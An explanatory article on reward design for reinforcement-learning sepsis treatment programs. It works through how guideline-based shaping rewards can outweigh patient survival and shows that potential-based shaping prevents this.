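# Reward shaping in clinical reinforcement learning: when guideline rewards outweigh the patient's outcome

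## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the results of earlier ones. Its designer defines a reward, a number that depends on what happens, and the program searches for the way of making decisions that yields the most total reward, without being told which decisions were right. The method became known through its use in games and simulated robotics. Medical researchers then applied it to treatments that doctors have to keep adjusting, such as sedation, mechanical ventilation and sepsis care.

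Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a program's learning. When the goal is survival, the program receives the outcome reward once, at the end of the stay, if the patient survives. Any rewards added along the way are shaping rewards. In medicine, many of these are guideline rewards, which are based on clinical guidelines. For example, the program might earn a few points for each period in which the patient's blood pressure stays in the recommended range. The program maximises the sum of all its rewards, so if the guideline rewards add up to enough, the highest-scoring way to treat patients may not be the one that keeps the most of them alive.

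### One patient in four-hour steps

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. It accounts for roughly 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current edition of the main international guideline. In septic shock the circulation also fails, and doctors try to restore it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. How to balance the two has long been disputed. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, list several open questions, including how much fluid a patient needs, when to start vasopressors and which targets to aim for.

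Take a patient of 78 in septic shock, with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mm Hg, a lactate of 3.9 mmol/L and a SOFA score of 10. These are the median values in a Japanese trial of septic shock in older people, as Yokoyama, Hayasaka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*. Three of the measurements that matter in the rest of the story are already there, and a fourth is common on general wards:

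- Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, the pressure that drives blood through the tissues.
- Lactate is a by-product of metabolism that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, though also for other reasons.
- The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24; higher is worse.
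- NEWS2 (the second version of the National Early Warning Score) adds up points for routine observations such as breathing rate, pulse and temperature, and nurses use it to spot patients who are getting worse.

Every four hours the program takes in the patient's latest measurements, which make up the *state*. The treatment for the next four hours is the *action*. The researchers behind the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis program, grouped patients' measurements into 750 typical states and divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The underlying mathematical model, a Markov decision process, rests on the assumption that the state contains everything in the patient's history that is relevant to what happens next, though a few dozen bedside measurements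 capture that information only approximately.

After each action comes a reward, which may be zero, and a new state. The stay as a whole is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Timing makes no difference when $\gamma = 1$, while each four-hour delay reduces a reward's weight by one per cent when $\gamma = 0.99$.

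Because nobody knows in advance how a patient will respond, the program works with averages. The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return from that state onward if treatment follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the doctor takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two fit together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

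The value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the patient's next state $s'$, averaged over the states that might follow. The best policy picks the action with the highest value in every state, assuming the best choices are also made later. Suppose that for the 78-year-old, a low dose of norepinephrine (a vasopressor) with little fluid has a value of 41, and a larger volume of fluid without the drug has a value of 38. The program recommends the first. That choice depends only on the three-point gap, so anything that adds four points to the second option reverses it.

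### One reward at the end of the stay

The AI Clinician is the standard example of a design that rewards only the patient's outcome. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston teaching hospital. An episode ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, and every step before the last brought zero.

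This reward is easy to interpret. Without discounting, a policy under which a share $p$ of patients survives has an average return of $200p - 100$, so the return rises only when more patients survive. The original discount factor of 0.99 also makes timing matter slightly. Patients' records in the data ran to about 14 steps, and a reward of 100 on the fourteenth step is worth about 88 at the first, so a quick recovery earns slightly more than a slow one and a late death is penalized slightly less than an early one. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas set the factor to 1 in *ICU-Sepsis*, a sepsis simulator based on the same records and much the same design, because they wanted survival to take priority over speed.

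A single reward at the end of each stay is hard to learn from, first because outcomes are scarce. Some 17,000 stays of about 14 steps contain around 240,000 treatment decisions but only 17,000 outcomes. The simulator has 716 states and 25 actions, which make 17,900 combinations, so there is only about one outcome for each combination the program has to evaluate, and many combinations rarely occur.

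Another problem is *credit assignment*, working out which of the many decisions deserves the credit or blame for the outcome. Choudhary and colleagues point out that when a patient dies, it is generally impossible to identify the steps that would have saved them. The outcome evaluates only the course of treatment as a whole. Q-learning, a common learning method, handles this by passing value backwards, adjusting the estimate for each step towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next state. At the start all those estimates are uninformative, so only the estimate for the final step before death or discharge can improve. If the program works through each stay from admission onward, each further pass carries the information back one more step. It therefore takes many passes to reach the first night, when the important decisions may have been made.

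The biggest problem is that most patients live or die for reasons that have little to do with the choice between one reasonable dose and another, such as age, other diseases, and the infection itself. In the simulator, Choudhary and colleagues found that 78% of patients survive if treatment is chosen at random, 78% under the doctors' policy as estimated from the records, and 88% under the best policy the simulator allows. The simulator excludes treatments that doctors rarely used in a given state, so "random" means random among fairly ordinary options, and its makers warn against drawing medical conclusions from it. But one would expect this pattern when all the options are defensible. Treatment changes survival by a few percentage points, and the rest depends on chance and prior illness. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance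 of detecting a rise in survival from 78% to 80%. A program that learns from outcomes alone has the same difficulty in each of hundreds of states.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off in rewarding only survival. Survival-only rewards are simpler and leave less room for design errors, but they need more data, make estimates of a policy's value less stable, and cannot express secondary aims such as a shorter stay or lower costs.

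### Why the program has to learn from old records

A program learning a game can make up for scarce feedback by playing more, even if it loses a million games while trying odd moves. A program learning to treat patients cannot try odd doses on them, so medical researchers mostly use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past records. What the doctors in those records did, consciously or from habit, is called the *behaviour policy*. It limits what the program can learn, because the records contain no evidence about treatments that the doctors never gave in a given situation. The program's designers also have to judge the new policy from hospital stays in which doctors followed the old one. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it has pitfalls of its own.

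Doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition. They give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who also die most often, so a naive reading of the records makes the drug look lethal. Comparing patients in the same state corrects for this to the extent that the state captures how ill they are.

When building the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues left out state transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data, to keep the program from recommending treatments that doctors had almost never given. The resulting policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had used. In their 2019 reply to critics, they called the system a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

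### Guidelines as a source of extra reward

Because outcomes are so scarce and experiments cannot be run, it is natural to add other medical knowledge to the reward, and much of it is already written down in clinical guidelines. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel of experts derives from a systematic review of the evidence. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 panel had 69 members from 23 countries and agreed on 129 statements. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), lists several that apply to the 78-year-old. The panel suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low after the initial fluids. It recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg for adults in septic shock, and suggests a range of 60 to 65 for those aged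 65 or over. It also suggests measuring lactate repeatedly to guide treatment.

Guideline statements like these solve several problems for a reward designer. Blood pressure is available at every step, so a reward for keeping it in range gives feedback every four hours instead of once per stay. The recommendation is based on randomised trials as well as experience, so it adds evidence that the program could not extract from 17,000 records. Doctors will also more readily accept advice that follows the rules they work by. Severity scores are similarly convenient. Other sepsis researchers have added rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate, using formulas that need closer examination.

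Guideline recommendations also differ in strength. Prescott and colleagues distinguish strong recommendations, which suit nearly every patient in the situation, from conditional ones, where the right choice may vary with the patient, the circumstances and the resources. They add that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit rigid performance metrics. A reward function is a very rigid metric, since no one reviews each case to allow for exceptions. Of the recommendations for the 78-year-old, only the general MAP target of 65 is strong, and it rests on moderate-certainty evidence. The fluid volume, the range for older patients and the lactate measurements are all conditional, with low-certainty evidence.

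Even a strong recommendation concerns a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the outcome because the two usually go together. A proxy can improve without the outcome improving, as trials of blood pressure targets show. In OPTPRESS, the trial that supplied the patient's values, investigators at 29 Japanese hospitals randomly assigned patients aged 65 and over to a MAP target of 80–85 or 65–70 mm Hg. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* reports that 39.3% of the high-target group had died after 90 days, against 28.6% of the low-target group. The investigators stopped the trial early, which tends to inflate an effect, so the true difference may well be smaller. An earlier trial in septic shock, SEPSISPAM, found almost no difference in 90-day mortality (43.8% against 42.3%), according to the German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025). *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic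 Ischemia and Mortality* pools three trials and gives mortality of 44.4% against 38.8%, a difference that could still be due to chance. None of these results favours the higher target, and harm from it is fairly likely in older patients but uncertain in general.

Within OPTPRESS, however, Yokoyama and colleagues found higher mortality among patients who spent more time below thresholds between 65 and 80 mm Hg. The 18 patients who never reached their assigned target all died within 90 days, but they had entered the trial far sicker than the rest, with a median lactate of 8.15 and a median SOFA score of 13. Much of the association therefore probably reflects how ill the patients were. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, call MAP a pragmatic bedside target that may not show whether the tissues are getting enough oxygen. A very low pressure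 is dangerous, and bringing the 78-year-old up from 58 is sound practice, but that doesn't mean every further rise helps the patient.

The panel recommends a target of 65 mm Hg *over higher targets*, but this is often shortened to "at least 65". A designer who programs the shortened version rewards a pressure of 85 as much as one of 66. The guideline also includes an explicit remark that doctors should not simply continue fluids until lactate returns to normal, but a reward for normal lactate encourages this.

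Komorowski and colleagues kept blood pressure out of the AI Clinician's reward because better short-term readings can accompany worse survival. In their 2019 reply, they cite trials in which blood pressure, urine output or oxygen improved in the short term but long-term survival worsened. They write that senior doctors often have to remind junior ones that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment. They therefore rewarded only 90-day survival and accepted the difficulties of learning from it.

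Most designers would like a reward between these extremes, with the patient's outcome counting most and the guideline helping to steer treatment. The relative weights are easy to misjudge because small rewards add up. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death earns −100, and each four-hour step in the recommended range earns two. Over 14 steps, a policy that always stays in the range collects 28 points more than one that never does, before discounting. In the sepsis simulator, the best possible treatment raises survival by only ten percentage points over random treatment, which is worth 20 points on average. How large can the added reward be before the program learns to sacrifice survival for it?

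## When extra rewards outweigh the outcome

The answer follows from the way the two kinds of reward add up. Write $O(\pi)$ for the average outcome return of a policy $\pi$ and $S(\pi)$ for its average shaping return. The program searches for the policy with the highest

$$J(\pi) = O(\pi) + w\,S(\pi)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the shaping rewards count. In many published designs, the designers chose the size of each bonus directly and used no separate weight, which amounts to $w = 1$. Others split the total weight between the ordinary reward and the shaping reward. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a sepsis program with an extra reward for decisions that a model of a human judge rated as better justified. They multiplied the ordinary reward by $1-\lambda$ and the extra one by $\lambda$. Dividing both by $1-\lambda$ leaves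 the ranking of policies unchanged and gives $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so tripling $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplies $w$ by nine.

### When two policies change places

Suppose policy A saves more patients and policy B collects more shaping reward. B has the higher total exactly when

$$w\,[S(B) - S(A)] > O(A) - O(B)$$

This condition depends only on differences between the two policies, so a bonus that both collect equally often cancels out, however large it is. A small bonus can determine whether the condition holds if B collects it much more often.

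To express the condition in terms of survival, suppose the outcome reward is $+R$ for survival and $-R$ for death, without discounting. If a share $p$ of patients survives under a policy, its average outcome return is $2Rp - R$, so each percentage point of survival is worth $2R/100$. The AI Clinician uses rewards of ±100, which makes each percentage point worth a reward of 2. With a guideline bonus of 2, one more step in the recommended range therefore adds as much to the return as one percentage point of survival.

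The same thing happens with rewards that look much more cautious. Take $R = 15$, the value that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, chose for one of the first sepsis programs to use shaping rewards. Their records cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 four-hour steps. Suppose treatment A saves 80% of patients and treatment B saves 76%. Their average outcome returns are

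$$O(A) = 15 \times (0.80 - 0.20) = 9.0 \qquad O(B) = 15 \times (0.76 - 0.24) = 7.8$$

If the program also earns a bonus for each step in which the patient's blood pressure meets the guideline target, and B meets it in six more steps than A, a bonus of 0.2 points per step closes the 1.2-point outcome gap. With any larger bonus, the program recommends B, and four more patients in every hundred die than under A. Yet at 0.2 points per step, meeting the target in all 18 steps would earn only 3.6 points, less than a quarter of the reward for surviving.

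### How much survival the program can give up

A designer seldom knows in advance which treatments will compete, but a general limit on the damage follows from the definition of the best policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest outcome return and $\pi_w$ the policy with the highest total. Since no policy has a higher total than $\pi_w$,

$$O(\pi_w) + w\,S(\pi_w) \ge O(\pi^*) + w\,S(\pi^*)$$

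Moving the terms around gives

$$O(\pi^*) - O(\pi_w) \le w\,[S(\pi_w) - S(\pi^*)] \le w\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the shaping range, the largest possible shaping return of an episode minus the smallest. The last step holds because averages cannot lie further apart than the extremes. With outcome rewards of $+R$ and $-R$ and no discounting, dividing by $2R$ turns the result into a limit on lost survival:

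$$p(\pi^*) - p(\pi_w) \le \frac{w\,\Delta}{2R}$$

In the example, 18 bonuses of 0.2 give a weighted range of 3.6, so the loss can be at most $3.6/30$, or 12 percentage points. The actual loss was four points. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, all 18 bonuses together would have to stay within 0.3, or less than 0.017 each. If the program finds a policy whose total reward is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best, $\varepsilon$ must be added to $w\Delta$ when calculating the maximum loss.

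The limit describes the worst case, and the middle expression in the derivation shows that a loss can occur only when the shaping reward conflicts with the outcome. If the policy that saves the most patients also collects the most shaping reward, no loss occurs at any weight. The trials of blood pressure targets suggest where to look for a conflict.

A related argument shows that a heavier weight never improves the outcome under the best policy for the total. Take two weights $w_1 < w_2$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

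$$O(\pi_1) + w_1 S(\pi_1) \ge O(\pi_2) + w_1 S(\pi_2)$$
$$O(\pi_2) + w_2 S(\pi_2) \ge O(\pi_1) + w_2 S(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two lines gives $(w_2 - w_1)[S(\pi_2) - S(\pi_1)] \ge 0$, so the heavier weight yields at least as much shaping return. Substituting this into the first line gives $O(\pi_1) \ge O(\pi_2)$. The outcome therefore stays the same or gets worse as the weight rises, and it is best at a weight of zero.

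Measured results do not follow this pattern exactly. *DeepEN* (2025) describes a program for tube feeding in intensive care, trained on the records of 11,378 patients. Its designers scaled the shaping rewards so that their median sum over a stay was a set fraction of the outcome reward, and tried fractions from 0 to 0.5. They found the greatest reduction in mortality at 0.2, while larger fractions increasingly pulled the program away from survival. The decline above 0.2 fits the argument, but the improvement from 0 to 0.2 must have another cause, because adding a shaping reward cannot raise the best attainable survival. Presumably the extra feedback helps the program learn, since it can bring a program that has few outcomes to learn from closer to the best policy. The estimates come from records rather than a trial, so some of the difference may be noise.

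### Why it is not enough for survival to outrank death

A designer might instead check whether any patient who dies could get a higher total than a patient who survives. The lowest total for a survivor is $R$ plus the smallest weighted shaping return, and the highest for a patient who dies is $-R$ plus the largest. If the weighted range $w\Delta$ is below $2R$, every survivor has a higher total than every patient who dies. This condition compares single episodes, but the program chooses between policies, so the condition does not guarantee that survival comes first.

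With $R = 15$, the outcome gap between a survivor and a patient who dies is 30 points, and the weighted range is only 3.6, so every survivor scores higher than every patient who dies. The program still chooses treatment B, which saves fewer patients than A, once the bonus exceeds 0.2 per step. If 100 patients receive each treatment, four more die on B, which lowers its total reward by 4 × 30 = 120 points. But patients on B spend an average of six more steps in range, so a bonus of 0.2 adds back 100 × 6 × 0.2 = 120 points. Any larger bonus puts B ahead, because the outcome reward changes for only four patients while all 100 can earn the bonus.

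*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes two policies, one trained only to reduce pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. For the second, the researchers scaled both terms to run from 0 to 1 and gave mortality the larger weight, so that a full-unit rise in mortality outweighs any possible improvement in pain. But a full-unit rise means going from no patients dying to all of them dying, and an improvement in pain can still outweigh a smaller rise. For example, if mortality weighs twice as much as pain and each term counts once per stay, a policy with two more deaths per hundred patients scores better if it lowers the average pain term by more than 0.04.

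The choice of treatment usually changes the expected outcome reward by much less than $2R$. Of the 17,898 patients in the records that Raghu and colleagues used, 2,315 died, or about 13%. Saving all of them would raise the average outcome return by only 3.9 points, and no realistic policy comes near that. Shaping rewards can therefore change the program's recommendations even when they differ by far less than 30 points.

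In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) added up rewards over recorded stays and correlated the totals with mortality. A reward that combined SOFA, lactate and survival had a correlation of −0.63, almost the same as the −0.64 for a survival-only reward. The outcome term was evidently large enough to separate most survivors from most patients who died. This does not show whether the combined reward would correctly rank two policies whose survival rates differ by a few percentage points.

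### How discounting shrinks the outcome

The calculations so far treat a reward as worth the same whenever it arrives. With a discount factor below 1, the outcome reward loses the most, because it comes last. Take a two-week stay in hourly steps, 336 in all, with $\gamma = 0.99$. At admission, an outcome reward of 100 is worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{336} \approx 3.4$$

and a bonus of 1 in every step is worth

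$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{336}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 97$$

Each bonus is a hundredth of the outcome reward, but at admission the bonuses together are worth nearly thirty times as much as that reward. With a reward of −100 for death, the difference between certain survival and certain death at the end of the stay is worth about 6.8 points at admission. Eight hours in the target range at the start of the stay are worth more, at 7.7 points.

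Without discounting, the outcome reward keeps its full value of 100, but the bonuses add up to 336. On long stays, a bonus of 1 is too large with or without discounting. Discounting mainly changes how long a stay must be before the bonuses outweigh the outcome, and it makes that length hard to see from the coefficients.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. The same two weeks contain 84 four-hour steps. After discounting at 0.99 per step, an outcome reward of 100 has a value of 43, and the bonuses have a total value of 57. Switching from four-hour to hourly data while leaving the factor at 0.99 discounts the future four times as fast. Keeping the same rate would require an hourly factor of about 0.9975. Discounting has a modest effect in Raghu and colleagues' 72-hour window, where a factor of 0.99 would reduce the outcome reward by about 16% over 18 steps.

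Discounting also distorts early decisions more than late ones. With 24 hourly steps left, the outcome reward of 100 is worth 79 and the remaining bonuses are worth 21. The same reward function therefore gives survival more weight than the bonuses on the last day but less on the day of admission, when treatment may matter most.

A higher discount factor has its own drawback when the data are fixed. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) reports this difficulty with a final reward for ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. If the researchers gave this reward a high weight, the short-term rewards became irrelevant. With a low weight, the program failed to connect the final reward with earlier decisions unless the discount factor was high, and a high factor can make the estimated action values much less stable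 where there are few records.

### What published formulas add up to

Raghu and colleagues were aware that shaping rewards could take over. Their reward for each step before the last is

$$r = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

where $\Delta$ now stands for the change since the previous step and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The program pays a small penalty while organ failure persists, gains when the SOFA score falls, and gains when lactate falls. The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to the change itself for small changes and levels off at 1 for large ones. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest changes in lactate were far above the average, and it limits the lactate term to 2 points per step in either direction. They chose the form and the coefficients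 so that the added reward "would not eclipse" the 15 points for survival.

Riachi and colleagues reproduced the formula in their 2021 review, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes training a language-model agent with the same coefficients and the same ±15 for survival or death. According to the paper, tanh keeps the intermediate rewards from dominating the outcome. The design also includes a fixed penalty of 10 for violating sepsis guidelines. Because the rewards for survival and death differ by 30, avoiding the penalty is worth as much as a 33-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, before the researchers clip extreme totals.

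*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) raised the outcome reward to 25 but raised the SOFA terms much more. It also penalised the level of the SOFA score at every step, not just its persistence. (The printed formula subtracts a lactate value from itself, but the intended term is evidently the change since the previous step.) *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment* (Huang, Cao and Rahmani, 2022) based the reward on SOFA alone. Its formula gives a bonus while the score is below 6 and a penalty while it is above 6, with no reward for survival or death.

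Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a reward based on NEWS2, the early warning score used on general wards. They scaled the score to run from 0 to 1, subtracted it at every step, and subtracted one more point if the patient died.

The table gives the smallest and largest undiscounted sums that each formula allows over a full-length episode. They are calculated from the coefficients, assuming that SOFA can take any value from 0 to 24 and lactate can change by any amount.

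| Design | Shaping reward per step | Steps | Smallest and largest sum | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | −0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0; −0.125 × change in SOFA; −2 tanh(change in lactate) | 18 | about −39 to +39 | +15 or −15 |
| Wang and colleagues | −0.1 × SOFA; −1 × change in SOFA; −2 tanh(change in lactate) | 12 | about −74 to +46 | +25 or −25 |
| Huang and colleagues | −0.25 tanh(SOFA − 6); −0.2 × change in SOFA | 21 | about −9.5 to +9.5 | none |
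| Luo and colleagues, NEWS2 version | −(NEWS2 scaled to 0–1) | 18 | −18 to 0 | 0 or −1 |

In every row, the shaping range exceeds the gap between the rewards for survival and death, so the coefficients alone don't even guarantee that a survivor gets a higher total reward than a patient who dies. Real patients stay well inside these extremes, because lactate can't fall by several mmol/L in each of 18 consecutive steps and a SOFA score doesn't drop from 24 to 0 in three days.

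It is fairer to judge the formulas by ordinary changes, each converted into the gain in survival probability that would earn the same reward. Under Raghu and colleagues' formula, a one-point fall in SOFA is worth 0.125 points, or a modest 0.4 percentage points of survival. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L within one step is worth 1.5 points, or five percentage points of survival. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the same fall in lactate is worth three percentage points, and the one-point fall in SOFA is worth two, plus another 0.2 for every later step at the lower score. These rates would be reasonable if each improvement raised survival by that much, but the outcome reward would then already include the gain, and the extra reward would count it a second time.

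In the NEWS2 version, the patient's outcome makes up a small part of the return. Luo and colleagues report an average return of −4.39 for the clinicians in their test data. Death would account for at most one of those points even if every patient died, so at least three-quarters of the average comes from the early warning score.

### Stays that are too long or too short

When a program is rewarded at every step, its total reward depends on both the patient's condition and the number of steps. A program that sets only fluids and vasopressors cannot discharge patients, but its choices affect how soon they recover or die, and therefore how long the episode lasts.

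Bonuses favour long stays. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a patient with a stable SOFA score of 4 earns 0.24 points every four-hour step, which adds up to 5.1 over 21 steps. A patient who does just as well but leaves intensive care after six steps earns 1.4. The shorter stay is better for the patient and the hospital, but the formula doesn't make up for the missing bonuses. A bonus for blood pressure in range also favours long stays.

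*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* moves its reward for ventilator-free days from the end of the stay to every step. The paper notes that repeating a final reward this way normally makes a program prefer longer episodes, but considers the problem solved because its reward falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. It judges a survival reward unsuitable for every step because that reward has no such decline. How far the decline helps depends on its shape. If the reward per step falls linearly with episode length, the total is greatest at half the maximum length, so below that point longer episodes still earn more.

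Penalties have the opposite effect. Suppose the program loses points equal to the patient's NEWS2 score at each step. It loses 144 points if a patient stays at 8 for 18 steps and survives, but only 24 if the patient stays at 8 and dies after three steps. If the outcome reward for survival is less than 120 points higher than for death, the program scores higher when this patient dies early.

Luo and colleagues' version has a smaller scale but the same problem. If the scaling divides the score by its maximum of 20, a score of 8 becomes 0.4, and the survivor's total is −7.2. The patient who dies after three steps loses 1.2 for the score and 1 for the death, for a total of −2.2, which is five points higher than the survivor's.

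A sufficient gap is easier to find here than with the two treatments. The saving of 120 points comes only with a death, so an outcome gap above 120 makes each such death a net loss. But with the AI Clinician's rewards of ±100, the saving still reduces the gap from 200 to 80 for this patient, so any other bonus above 80 points would outweigh what remains.

A time penalty can also be deliberate. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017) describes a program that loses points for each additional hour on the ventilator, which encourages the shorter ventilation its designers wanted. The program also receives a large final reward when the patient comes off the ventilator successfully. This reward matters for safety as well as for learning, because a patient who dies also stops accumulating hours.

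Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c$ times the average length of stay to a policy's total, so the constant acts as a reward or a penalty for time. For example, "minus NEWS2" and "20 minus NEWS2" contain the same information about the patient, and they would rank every pair of policies identically if all episodes had the same length. When lengths differ, they can rank policies in opposite orders. With "minus NEWS2", a patient whose score stays at 8 has a higher total over three steps than over 18 (−24 versus −144). With "20 minus NEWS2", the same patient earns 12 points per step, so the longer episode has the higher total (216 versus 36).

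It is uncertain how much a program can gain this way from real records. In Raghu and colleagues' data, survivors spent almost as long in intensive care on average as patients who died (57.6 hours and 58.8 hours). But the program learns from differences between treatments in particular states, which may be larger than the difference between these averages.

### A limit on each step does not limit the sum

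The lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' formula has a further weakness, which comes from the function meant to keep it in check. Suppose a patient's lactate rises by 3 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three. It ends where it began. The rewards are

$$-2\tanh(3) + 3 \times 2\tanh(1) \approx -1.99 + 4.57 = +2.58$$

The program whose patient got worse and then recovered scores 2.6 points more than one whose patient was stable throughout. This happens because the limit of 2 points per step cuts the penalty for the sudden rise from 6 points to 2, but takes much less off the reward for each gradual fall.

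Each such loop takes four steps, so four fit into the 18 steps of a record. Together they earn 10.3 points, as much as a rise of 34 percentage points in the chance of survival. Six loops would earn 15.5 points, more than the reward for survival, but would need a record of 24 steps. These figures are calculated from the published formula, not taken from observed behaviour. Nobody can control lactate that precisely with fluids and vasopressors, and a treatment that made it jump by 3 mmol/L would probably also cause deaths, which would lower the outcome reward.

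The same arithmetic has a more ordinary consequence, which needs no loop. The 78-year-old arrived with a lactate of 3.9. Suppose it falls to 1.2 over the 72 hours. If the whole fall happens in the first step, the program earns

$$2\tanh(2.7) \approx 2.0$$

If it is spread evenly over 18 steps of 0.15, the program earns

$$18 \times 2\tanh(0.15) \approx 5.4$$

Slow recovery earns 3.4 points more than fast recovery, equivalent to 11 percentage points of survival, although both courses start and end at the same values and lactate stays high for far longer in the slow one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slow course still earns 4.9 points. A program that followed this reward closely could therefore favor the treatment that clears lactate gradually.

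The reward also depends on how often clinicians measure lactate. Tan and colleagues, who trained one of their comparison policies on a variant of this reward, filled gaps in the records by carrying the last measured value forward. If nobody had taken a new sample from the 78-year-old until the final step, the records would have shown a single fall of 2.7, which earns a reward of 2.0. Frequent samples from the same patient would have earned up to 5.4, with the extra points due to the laboratory schedule rather than the treatment.

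Without tanh, all these differences disappear. If the reward were simply −2 times the change in lactate, the rise of 3 would subtract 6 points and the three falls would add 6. The patient's recovery from 3.9 to 1.2 would add 5.4 points at any speed, apart from discounting. Each step's reward would be the difference between two values of the same score, so the intermediate values would cancel, leaving only the first and last. Potential-based shaping relies on this cancellation.

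Some ventilation programs already use a reward that nearly has this form. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an outcome reward of ±1 for 90-day survival and a step reward based on the change in a modified APACHE II score, another measure of how ill a patient is, divided by the score's total range. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) gives the same reward with an explicit weight $\lambda$ on the score. The sum of the step rewards depends only on the first and last scores, so a program gains nothing by making a patient worse and then collecting points for the recovery. The last score still affects the total, however. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the patient a tenth of the range better off after 72 hours adds 0.1 points, as much as raising the chance of 90-day survival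 by five percentage points.

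## Potential-based shaping and the conditions it needs

The last score drops out of the total as well if the designer takes it back when the episode ends. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping rewards built in this way leave the best policies exactly as they were, however large the rewards are. The designer first assigns a number to every state, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$. In sepsis this could be minus the SOFA score, so that healthier states have a higher potential. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the discounted change in potential:

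$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Under conditions that need some care, adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal. The theorem holds for any potential, even a medically absurd one, although a poor choice can slow the program's learning.

### Why the rewards cancel

Take an episode of $N$ steps that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

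$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the shaping return. Arriving at $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. If the last potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The program has no influence on the patient's state at admission, so the shaping return is the same under every policy. For two policies A and B, $S(B) - S(A) = 0$, so the policy that saves fewer patients cannot rank higher at any weight $w$.

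The same sum can start at any later state $s$, where it leaves $-\Phi(s)$. Shaping therefore changes the action values in a simple way:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

For the 78-year-old, norepinephrine had a value of 41 and extra fluid a value of 38. Subtracting a potential of −10, for a SOFA score of 10, changes the values to 51 and 48, which are still three points apart. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, notes that this identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that falls two points short of the best without shaping also falls two points short with it, which is useful because programs seldom find the exact optimum.

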